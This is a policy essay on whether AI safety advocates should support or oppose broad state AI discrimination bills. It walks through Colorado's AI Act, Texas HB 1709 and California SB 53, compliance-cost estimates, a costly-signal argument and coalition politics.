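# Should AI Safety Advocates Distance Themselves from Broad AI Discrimination Bills?

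## The two kinds of AI bill and the three stances

American states have passed most of the country's AI law. Two kinds of state bill concern AI safety advocates, the people and groups whose main aim is to prevent mass harm from the most capable AI systems. Frontier-safety bills, which the advocates themselves promote, place duties on the few companies that develop the most capable models, to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Harm-based bills address damage that AI already does in ordinary use. The broadest require businesses to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment or impact on a protected group that results from an automated decision system, such as a hiring tool that marks down older applicants. Both kinds reach legislators labeled as AI regulation, so advocates have to decide whether to endorse, oppose or stay neutral on a discrimination bill.

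### Colorado's AI Act, step by step

The best-known discrimination law is Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205. Its sponsors introduced it on April 10, 2024, and within four weeks it had passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7 (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) call it the first US law to regulate high-risk AI comprehensively and trace its design to a Connecticut bill. Companies were to comply from February 1, 2026, but the legislature delayed that date to June 30, 2026, and then repealed the act. The 2024 text is still the clearest example of what a broad discrimination bill requires.

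The duties depended on how a system was used, whatever its size or sophistication. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision materially affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got any of eight things: education, employment, a financial or lending service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. A substantial factor was any AI output that helped make the decision and could change it. A fairly simple scoring model could therefore qualify, and even the most powerful language model was high-risk only if someone used it in such a decision, such as whether to hire a person or approve a loan. Spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters were also excluded unless used this way.

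That is a low bar, as supporters intended. In their *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, thirteen labor, consumer and civil-rights organizations defended it by pointing to New York City's earlier hiring ordinance, which covers only tools that replace or dominate human judgment. Employers there could decide for themselves that their tools weren't covered, and the organizations cited a study that found companies had almost totally ignored the ordinance.

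Suppose a trucking company in Denver with 300 employees buys a tool that scores job applications, and its recruiters read the applications from the top score down. The vendor that built the tool is the developer, and the trucking company is the deployer because it uses the tool to make decisions about people. A commentary in the National Law Review noted that employers would almost certainly be deployers, particularly in hiring.

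The vendor had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination arising from the uses it intended and sold the tool for. It also had to give the trucking company documents describing the tool's purpose, its known harmful uses, the type of data used to train it, how the vendor had tested it for performance and bias, and how a person should monitor it. These had to be detailed enough for the buyer to complete its own impact assessment, but the vendor could leave out trade secrets. On its website, the vendor had to list the types of high-risk system it sold and explain how it managed the risk of discrimination. If its own testing or a credible report from a customer showed that the tool had caused discrimination, the vendor had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. Rice and colleagues report that industry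 objected to this last duty, arguing that a developer is badly placed to discover discrimination by its customers.

The trucking company had heavier duties. It too owed applicants reasonable care, and it also needed a risk-management program, meaning a policy that set out who looks for discrimination risks, how they look, and what they do about any they find. The program had to be reasonable given the company's size and a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

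Then came the impact assessment, a written review of the tool. It had to cover:

- the tool's purpose, intended uses and benefits
- any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the company had done about it
- the data going in and the scores coming out
- the metrics for judging performance, and the tool's known limits
- what the company tells applicants about the tool
- how the company monitors it once it is running

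The company had to repeat the assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. It had to keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the tool. It could pay someone else to do the work, or reuse a similar assessment written to comply with another law. The act prescribed no bias test, so the company could choose how to measure bias. New York City's ordinance does prescribe audits, and critics have faulted its metrics. In Colorado, by contrast, Rice and colleagues note the complaint that companies had too much room to declare their own systems fair.

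If a 58-year-old dispatcher applied for a job, the company had to tell her before making its decision that an AI tool would play a part, what the tool was for and, in plain language, what it was. If the company turned her down, it had to give her the main reasons, including how much the tool's score had contributed, what type of data the score was based on and where that data came from. If the tool had misread two years at a previous employer as a gap in her work history, she could correct the error. She could also appeal, with a human reviewer if that was technically feasible. None of this would tell her whether the tool gives older people lower scores in general. The company had to check for that itself in an annual review and notify the attorney general within 90 days if it found discrimination.

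A firm with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the program, the assessment and the public statement about its systems if it did not train the tool on its own data, used it as the developer intended and gave consumers the developer's own assessment. It still had to provide the notices, reasons and appeals. The trucking company, with 300 employees, is too large for this exemption. If the company had retrained the tool on its past hiring records and this had created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, it would also have become a developer, with a developer's duty of care.

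Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The act created a rebuttable presumption that a company meeting the listed requirements had used reasonable care, so the state would have had to prove that it hadn't. A company also had a defense if it found and fixed a violation itself while following the NIST framework or an equivalent. Applicants could not sue under the act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted to give them that right and feared that the presumption would make ordinary discrimination claims harder to prove. That fear looks overstated, since the text limits the presumption to cases the attorney general brings.

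Even the act's supporters disliked parts of it. The coalition wanted a flat ban on discriminatory systems instead of a duty of care, because existing civil-rights law prohibits discrimination no matter how careful the employer has been. Polis, by contrast, worried that the act appeared to cover disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice hits one protected group harder than others. In his signing statement, he urged legislators to focus on intentional discrimination. He also hoped for preemption, a federal law that would block or replace state laws on the same matter. People also dispute how much compliance would have cost a company like the one in Denver.

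### A law for a handful of developers

The trucking company has no duties under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* describes the act as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI.

The statute, reproduced in the document archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), first defines the models it covers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained one or begun to, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. In the act's opening findings, legislators wrote that they wanted to track serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies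 behind the frontier.

The harms are also on a different scale. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A hiring tool that rejected every applicant over fifty would not meet this definition.

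Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, follow it, and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, and a violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

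Nothing in this list sets a limit on how much risk a developer may take. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the approach as a response to a dilemma about evidence, in which writing rules too early may lock in bad policy and writing them too late may leave people exposed. The state therefore first makes companies disclose what they know and gives public bodies the means to check it.

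Other frontier bills have gone further. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. It also would have put duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). New York enacted RAISE on December 19, 2025, subject to an amendment the governor had negotiated (IAPP, *The new frontier*). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law that requires yearly independent audits of large AI companies (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The laws in all three states have transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at their core, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)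 from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). In September 2026 Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

Colorado's act and California's bind sets of companies that barely overlap, though a legislator skimming summaries might think the laws are similar. Both rely on written risk frameworks, public disclosures, reports to the state and enforcement by an attorney general. Colorado's act had no revenue or data threshold of the kind usual in state privacy laws, so it reached anyone doing business in the state who built or used a high-risk system.

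This affects who opposes each kind of bill. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business at large, objected to Colorado's act partly because it might make it harder for small firms to adopt AI. The objection to SB 53 recorded in Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* came from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which complained about burdens on AI companies and about states regulating the industry at all.

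### The organizations

Groups that lobby on catastrophic risk include Americans for Responsible Innovation, based in Washington; Encode, which began as a youth organization called Encode Justice; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; and the Future of Life Institute, best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Their agendas differ, and some also work on nearer-term harms.

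The civil-rights and consumer groups mostly came to AI from work on privacy, discrimination or product safety. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy & Technology work on privacy and civil liberties in technology, and Consumer Reports combines product testing with advocacy. All three signed the Colorado coalition letter, along with the ACLU of Colorado, the state AFL-CIO and a Teamsters local. These organizations see the dispatcher's rejected application as the central case, and they were working on such cases well before frontier models existed.

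The two sides overlap. Encode started in 2020 as a campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Outside organizations can formally sponsor bills in California, and the State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors. It also lists support from a large coalition of civil-society, labor and AI safety groups, and from Anthropic, one of the companies the law would bind.

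### Endorsing, staying neutral, opposing

A group endorses a bill when it publicly supports passage by signing a support letter, registering support with a committee, sending a witness to testify in favor or urging the governor to sign. A group opposes a bill when it takes any of these steps against it, as two tech-industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, did when they asked Governor Polis to veto SB 24-205. Private lobbying against a bill also counts as opposition, whatever the public record shows.

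Staying neutral means taking no position on whether the bill should pass. A neutral group usually says nothing about the bill, but it may answer legislators' questions, give technical testimony, or tell reporters that the bill is outside its field. It can also acknowledge the bill's good points without explicitly endorsing it, as OpenAI and Meta did with SB 53.

Requests for amendments are harder to classify because groups with any of these positions make them. A workable test is what the group does if it doesn't get the change. Consumer Reports asked Colorado to close what it saw as loopholes but still urged Polis to sign the bill, so it was endorsing it. A group that will fight the bill until legislators narrow it is opposing it, even if it calls its letter constructive feedback.

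A group's position can also depend on the version of the bill. Labor and consumer groups opposed the original version of Colorado's bill but accepted it after compromises, one of which narrowed an exemption for confidential business information to cover only trade secrets. They later warned that if industry reopened those provisions, they would push for changes in the opposite direction.

Endorsing, opposing and staying neutral on a broad discrimination bill each carry a risk for AI safety advocates. Such a bill puts duties on ordinary employers, lenders and landlords, so it can make enemies far outside the AI industry. If advocates endorse it, lawmakers and voters who come to resent it may also turn against frontier-safety bills (blame by association), and a broad enough preemption law could override both kinds of state law at once. If advocates oppose it, civil-rights, consumer and labor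 groups may not support the next frontier bill (ally loss), and a small movement can hardly replace those groups' members and standing with legislators. Neutrality avoids both risks only if the discrimination bill's opponents can tell the two kinds of bill apart and its supporters do not resent advocates for staying silent.

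## The case for opposing broad discrimination bills

The argument for opposing these bills in public has four steps:

1. Broad discrimination bills impose real costs on a very large number of ordinary firms.
2. They do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.
3. Opponents of regulation will present all AI bills as one thing, so frontier-safety bills will suffer blame by association.
4. Advocates can show that they don't favor every AI rule only by openly opposing some.

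No single writer holds all four. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center when he wrote about these bills, has made the fullest case about cost. The AI-policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that most rules on present harms do little for frontier safety, and that safety advocates are hurt by the perception that they like any regulation. Neither takes the last step. Ball opposes the bills because he thinks they are bad policy, and Leicht wants safety groups to bargain quietly. There is no sign that a catastrophic-risk organization has formally opposed a broad discrimination bill, so open opposition seems to be untried, although a letter in some state's committee files could have escaped notice.

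### Ball's analysis of the Texas bill

In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, filed HB 1709, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. Like Colorado's act, it targeted algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions. In an essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Ball called it by far the most aggressive AI regulation with a serious chance of becoming law in America. He considered it much more aggressive than SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier AI bill.

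His ranking is based on breadth. SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to take reasonable care to avoid harms above $500 million, while HB 1709 would have required reasonable care to avoid discrimination, regardless of a model's size or cost. This duty would have applied to developers, including firms that only fine-tune someone else's model, to distributors such as cloud providers, and to every deployer that wasn't a small business. A company could have been liable for unintentional discrimination. The bill would also have created a Texas AI council with power to issue binding rules on ethical AI, whereas SB 1047's regulator would have had narrow rulemaking authority. Fines could have reached $200,000 per violation, plus $40,000 a day for firms that flouted the law, as Meyer (2025) reported in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*.

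The bill exempted open-source models, but only if nobody used them as a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Ball thought this exemption was nearly worthless, because developers can't control how people use a model after publishing it.

Developers had to write a report on each high-risk model, developers and deployers each needed a firm-wide risk-management policy, and deployers also had to write an impact assessment for every separate use. The assessments multiply because thousands of firms may each put one model to several uses. An earlier draft, which Ball criticized in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, listed eight items for each assessment and extended the definition of consequential decisions to food, water, electricity and transportation. Ball asked whether an electrician who writes bids with a chatbot is affecting a customer's access to a service, and he suspected that many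 owners would do the paperwork just to be safe. The draft's exemption for small businesses weakens this example, since by Ball's own rough figure it covered those with less than $7.5 million in annual revenue.

Deployers and developers also had to revise these documents whenever someone substantially modified the model. Since developers change frontier language models almost monthly, Ball concluded that companies would be constantly writing and rewriting the documents.

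Suppose a hospital chain in Houston uses one language model to screen job applicants, rank patients for follow-up care and decide who gets a payment plan. It owes three assessments a year, or thirty-six if the model changes every month and every change counts. But Meyer reports that a deployer had 90 days after a modification to do the assessment, so the chain could probably cover three months of changes in one review, which brings the total to about twelve. If Texas officials had counted only changes that create a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, which is Colorado's test for retrained tools, most routine updates would not have required an assessment. Ball is right that the duties multiply, but by how much depends heavily on which changes count.

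Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology disagreed with Ball, telling Meyer that HB 1709 was far less burdensome than the EU's AI Act and should have been tougher. The draft had covered any AI output that contributed to a decision, but the filed bill covered only output that was a "substantial factor" in one. Scherer expected companies to avoid the bill's requirements by having a person rubber-stamp the result. He and Ball could both be right, since a bill can burden firms that comply in good faith while letting others avoid it. Texas passed a narrower law that sets a higher "intent" standard for proving bias, according to DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). But by February 2025, Ball had counted bills similar to HB 1709, filed or on the way, in eleven other states.

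### What compliance would cost

Because the American bills resemble the EU's AI Act, *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball, 2025) uses European figures to estimate that compliance could add as much as 17% to a company's AI spending, and more typically 5 to 15%. Ball appears to have misread both numbers, which come from work for the European Commission. CEPS, the think tank that did the cost study, had already corrected a similar mistake in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which relied on the same 17%. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and only at companies that don't already do any of what the law requires. The 5 to 15% range is the share of AI systems that the Commission expected to be high-risk, not a cost.

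If a tenth of AI systems are high-risk, as CEPS assumed, compliance would cost at most about 1.7% of all AI spending. But the cost to individual firms could still be large. CEPS estimated that a company that makes high-risk AI and has no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it.

Ball does have a good point about timing. The Europeans made their calculations before ChatGPT, when most AI tools had one narrow purpose, whereas a general model can end up in many covered uses. In Colorado, for example, legislative analysts first assumed that SB 24-205 wouldn't apply to any existing state computer system. Software makers then built generative features into ordinary products, and the state's technology office had to catalog those products and evaluate their risk. Such changes would raise the share of systems covered, but the figure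 would get back to 17% only if every AI system a company used were high-risk.

Most American cost estimates come from opponents of the bills. In Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), Adam Kovacevich, chief executive of the tech-industry coalition Chamber of Progress, put the cost of Virginia's HB 2094 at $290 million. He cited his own organization's analysis and didn't explain the method. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy gave a range too wide to plan around, warning that small businesses could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year.

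The most alarming projection is for Colorado, where Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025), in *Unintended Costs*, projected that the state's act would lead to roughly 40,000 lost jobs in 2030 across six sectors, including finance and health care. They wrote for the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise research group founded by business and community leaders. They assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1% in each sector, then used a commercial model of the state's economy to estimate the effect on jobs. They called the 1% conservative but said they had little data to go on, and it remains uncertain whether the act would raise costs that much. When they looked at actual duties, in human-resources departments, they assumed that spending on HR technology would rise by 5 to 10%. That gave a direct cost of $50 million to $99 million and, at the upper end, about 1,500 fewer jobs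 in 2030.

Their estimate for developers has a similar weakness. Other economists had found that venture-capital deals in the EU raised about 40% less money after its privacy law took effect. Young and colleagues estimated 764 fewer jobs when they applied this drop to venture capital in Colorado, and 30,359 fewer when they applied it to the growth of the whole technology sector. They also mostly left out effects on consumers, where any benefit of the act would show up.

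The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimated that a package of new privacy rules would cover 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year. Officials counted the businesses covered, then estimated the time and wages that each new task would take. Cybersecurity audits made up most of the cost. The rules on automated decisions accounted for $835 million, falling to between $125 million and $250 million a year. A regulator has some reason to make its own rules look cheap, and CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, released a report that called the figures too low because they ignored how consumers and businesses would react.

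The agency then cut the rules back. According to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), the revision was expected to save 83% of the cost of the automated-decision rules. The savings came partly from covering only tools that decide without human involvement and partly from deleting duties to check certain systems for discrimination, so the cheaper version also protected people less. The California Privacy Protection Agency's final *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the cost of the whole package at $4.8 billion over ten years. A typical business would pay about $6,000 to $65,000 at the start and around $20,000 a year after that. The statement also lists $282 billion in benefits, but the agency based that figure on reduced cybercrime and put no value on preventing discrimination.

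By these figures, a rule of this kind costs a typical company tens of thousands of dollars, which is a nuisance but rarely enough to put it out of business. But the number of companies affected may matter more for backlash than the cost to each. SB 53 binds a handful of developers, while California's privacy rules cover more than 52,000 businesses, all of which can complain to their legislators.

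### Little safety, and a shared label

Hardly anyone disputes that discrimination bills do little to prevent catastrophe. Colorado's act, for example, would not have covered a chatbot that helped someone build a weapon. HB 1709 was a partial exception because its AI council could have written rules for AI development in general, but Ball counted that power against the bill. Leicht makes the broader claim that public worry about jobs and child safety mostly produces rules that companies can easily dodge, and that such rules can't do much about something as complex as frontier safety.

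There is decent evidence that opponents lump the two kinds of bill together. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has fought both on much the same grounds. *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* warned Virginia against copying European mandates that limit innovation. R Street also hosts a *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, which objected that compliance would be expensive and could drive businesses out of the state. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* argued that the benefits of New York's frontier bill were speculative and its harms real. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* likewise criticizes "many of today's state AI bills" as a group and objects to the burden on small developers.

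Ball, however, can tell the bills apart. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he proposed a federal law that would make the biggest AI developers disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks. Critics who have read the bills closely won't need a letter from a safety group to learn that the bills differ, so the letter would have to persuade people with less time to read them.

### Why opposition might be believed

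Suppose a safety group asks a state senator to support a frontier bill. The senator can't tell whether the group wants narrow rules for the largest developers and nothing else, or likes AI regulation in general and has started with the most famous companies. The group says it wants only narrow rules, but that is easy to say, and a group that liked all regulation would say it too. Silence about a discrimination bill doesn't help the senator tell them apart either, because groups of both kinds often stay silent out of tact or for lack of staff.

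Public opposition is more informative because it is what economists call a costly signal. It harms both kinds of group, but it does more harm to a group that likes regulation in general than to one that wants only frontier rules. Let *B* be the credibility a group gains by opposing the discrimination bill, *A* the ally loss it suffers, and *V* the value it places on the bill. A group that wants only frontier rules has *V* close to zero, so it gains from opposing whenever *B* is greater than *A*. A group that likes regulation in general also damages something it wants, so it gains only when *B* is greater than *A* + *V*. If *B* falls between *A* and *A* + *V*, only the narrow group will oppose the bill, and the senator can safely conclude that a group opposing it wants only frontier rules.

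Opposing a broad discrimination bill is a credible signal to lawmakers partly because it loses advocates allies. If opposition had almost no downside and credibility were valuable, even a group that favored regulation in general might sign a letter against the bill. So if advocates soften their opposition until civil-rights groups no longer mind it, they can't expect it to impress lawmakers.

The senator may also have a third kind of group in mind, one that quietly serves the AI industry. Such a group would oppose discrimination bills too. Civil-rights groups would surely suspect such a motive, and they might take the letter as a sign of industry ties.

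Opposing broad bills is also not the only way advocates can show restraint. When they back a frontier bill that exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue, they give up coverage that someone who favors regulation for its own sake would want. This is a weaker signal than opposition but still a credible one, and it doesn't require them to attack anyone else's bill.

### Leicht's bargain

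Leicht would have safety advocates make a different kind of concession, through a trade. Writing before the 2026 midterm elections, he argued that their influence was about to shrink. As voters notice AI, they worry about jobs and children, and politicians follow them. Labor and child-safety groups had welcomed safety advocates' help against a federal moratorium on state AI laws, since it would have blocked the laws each group wanted. But those groups have little reason to spend effort on a frontier rule. If advocates attach a frontier clause to a child-safety bill, Leicht expects the sponsors to drop it as soon as it gets in the way of a deal. He also expected Leading the Future, an industry super-PAC that launched with $100 million, to get the clauses that few voters care about removed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that he had earlier argued against building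 a mass movement at all, because he thought crude messages would come to dominate it.

Leicht concludes that advocates should make a deal while they still have something to offer. Congress would pass strong, narrow rules for frontier developers. In return, it would preempt state laws on frontier safety and on some other matters where differing state rules seem especially burdensome. Advocates would agree not to load the bill with provisions on present harms, since each addition makes the deal less attractive to the other side. Ball's version offered frontier transparency in exchange for a three-year bar on certain kinds of new state AI law. Leicht thinks that's too little, because copying SB 53 into federal law wouldn't be worth the risk to advocates' alliances. He suggests at least light testing of models before release, or modest regulation of frontier companies themselves.

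Leicht doesn't single out discrimination laws for preemption, but critics accuse those laws of creating exactly such a "burdensome patchwork." For a civil-rights group, such a trade would be worse than a hostile letter about one bill in one state, because it could invalidate the laws in every state.

He knows that advocates who had shown interest would face consequences within their coalition if a deal fell through, so he wants the talks kept private. Safety groups with close allies on the left could voice mild reservations in public and privately tell congressional offices that they won't fight. This is nearly the opposite of the costly signal. It would persuade only the few people in the negotiating room, and if it leaked, allies would learn that advocates had bargained away the allies' laws and misled them about it.

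The scope of the preemption has since proved to be the hard part. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but harmful on balance as written because it would preempt so many state laws.

### The replies

Supporters of discrimination bills answer first that the harms are real, which Ball doesn't deny. He describes a system that recommended less care for Black patients because it had learned from records in which hospitals spent less on them. But he argues that such cases don't justify the cost of the bills, noting that a Washington Post survey of police departments found only eight false arrests from faulty facial recognition. Known cases are a poor guide to hidden ones, however. People usually find out when the police have arrested them by mistake, but the dispatcher in Denver would probably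 never learn that a hiring tool had marked her down for her age.

Kak and Myers-West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reject the complaint about burdens altogether. They describe the state rules as targeted and easy to administer, and say lobbyists had often cut them to the minimum before they passed. IAPP's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* reports that an analyst at the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit, also thought the bill's duties on deployers were reasonable in practice.

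Critics can't comfortably argue both that broad discrimination bills duplicate current civil-rights law and that they go far beyond it. Ball thinks existing law mostly covers the problem, as does Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Alphabet and Microsoft help fund. She told Meyer that HB 1709 would merely add a third layer to federal and state law. But Governor Polis's worry about disparate impact implies nearly the opposite. In his signing statement, quoted in R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, he treats regulating results "regardless of intent" as a departure from usual practice. If he's right, a law against intentional discrimination will often miss a badly trained hiring tool, because nobody intended to discriminate.

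How well existing law covers algorithmic discrimination probably varies by field. Federal employment law, for example, recognizes disparate impact, but a rejected applicant still has to discover the pattern and prove it. A safety group that opposes a broad bill might lose fewer allies if it called for stronger civil-rights law instead of a new AI regime, as Kovacevich did in Virginia. Civil-rights groups will take that proposal seriously only if the law can apply to what algorithms do.

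The strongest objection to opposing broad discrimination bills is that opponents of AI regulation will attack safety advocates anyway. SB 53 was a modest disclosure bill that had nothing to do with hiring or lending. AI companies still opposed it because they thought it would lead to further regulation, and the White House saw it as another reason to block state AI laws, according to Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. The New Republic reports that a draft executive order from President Trump singled out SB 53 as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress regulation was essential, and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision in SB 1047. Even people who share safety advocates' concerns may not support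 targeted bills. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, is puzzled by writers who believe that AI could kill millions and still argue against such bills.

None of this rules out an effect on undecided legislators, the audience that counts. But Leicht's description of the super-PAC suggests that a letter about discrimination would address the wrong grievance. He imagines its staff phoning congressional offices with a list of organizations to avoid, namely those that vocally opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. Opposing a hiring bill in Virginia wouldn't get a safety group off that list, though dropping its resistance to preemption might.

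## The case for endorsing them and building a wide alliance

If industry will fight safety advocates whatever they say about hiring tools, advocates may gain more by finding allies than by placating opponents. The most forceful proponents of this view want catastrophic-risk advocates to join with everyone who has a grievance against AI companies, including unions, parents, civil-rights groups and neighbors of data centers. But they seldom mention discrimination bills, and some of their reasons apply much better than others to such bills.

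### The merits

The simplest reason to endorse a discrimination bill is that it would help people. Without a law like Colorado's, the dispatcher in Denver gets only a rejection email. She doesn't learn that software scored her, so she can't point out that it misread her work history, and a lawyer would have nothing on which to base a case. If forty trucking companies have bought the same tool, she will get the same low score at all forty, which no single prejudiced recruiter could do to her. Tenants with faulty screening scores face the same problem, as do patients whose hospitals use software to decide who gets follow-up care.

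Existing civil-rights law is little help to people who don't know that a tool has scored them, and Colorado's duties to give notice, reasons and an appeal would have narrowed that gap. Europeans, at least, seem to want such rules. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a Eurobarometer summary in which 84% of Europeans wanted careful management of AI to protect privacy and make workplace decisions transparent, although most of them also viewed AI at work positively. Some AI ethics researchers also object to using "safety" to refer only to human extinction, because that implies a biased policing system is not a safety matter for the people it harms.

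A catastrophic-risk group doesn't have to endorse an AI discrimination bill just because it thinks the bill is good. It could approve of many bills on housing or health care and endorse none of them, because it works on something else. But a group that accepts Ball's view of the costs shouldn't endorse the bill to please its allies. That would be dishonest, and the allies would be unlikely to appreciate the endorsement if they learned what the group really thought.

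### Money and numbers

The political argument starts from the field's small size. US AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states organizing against data centers.

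Alex McCoy, who then led the left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied with constituencies that could lend it power, by which he meant people who turn up. He said organizers on the left put the worst-affected people at the center because those people fight hardest. He thought Congress would legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organized groups present would shape the result. John Sherman, a former television producer who is president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." By this he means working with parents worried about their children and towns worried about data centers.

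McCoy has a point about the money. By spring 2026 Leading the Future, the industry super-PAC network, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. Safety advocates may soon have much more to spend, since Leicht expects in *The Flood* that employees of AI companies will make large donations once those companies go public. But he also describes a 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district where money achieved little. Alex Bores, a champion of AI safety, had $19 million behind him and still lost to Micah Lasher, the presumed nominee from the start.

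It's less clear that a discrimination bill would recruit the people McCoy has in mind. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Transformer gives its own examples of people AI already hurts and the safety field underrepresents: first-generation graduates in a bad job market, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Colorado's act might have helped a graduate whom a hiring tool rejected unfairly, but it would have done nothing for the others.

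Humans First shows how quickly a wide alliance can split. The Center for AI Safety incubated the group and lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. It launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan organization, with McCoy running the left coalition and Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who helped organize the January 6 rally, running the right. In April it became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair, and McCoy has since left. Kremer said the group changed because supporters on each side wouldn't trust an organization tied to the other. Endorsing civil-rights legislation could strain the same trust, although a Republican filed the Texas bill.

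### What the public fears

Polls suggest that people are worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% two years earlier (Pew Research Center, *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*, 2026).

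Which fear ranks first in a poll depends on which harms the pollsters list. Anthropic (2026) found that 64% of Americans feared job loss and 56% feared becoming unable to think for themselves. YouGov polled 51,993 people aged 16 and over online in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. Respondents rated each of twenty listed harms on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" as worried. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., used a list of sixteen, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Neither discrimination nor extinction made the top three in either poll.

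Advocates need people to act, and worry doesn't necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. In October 2025 they and their colleagues tested eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

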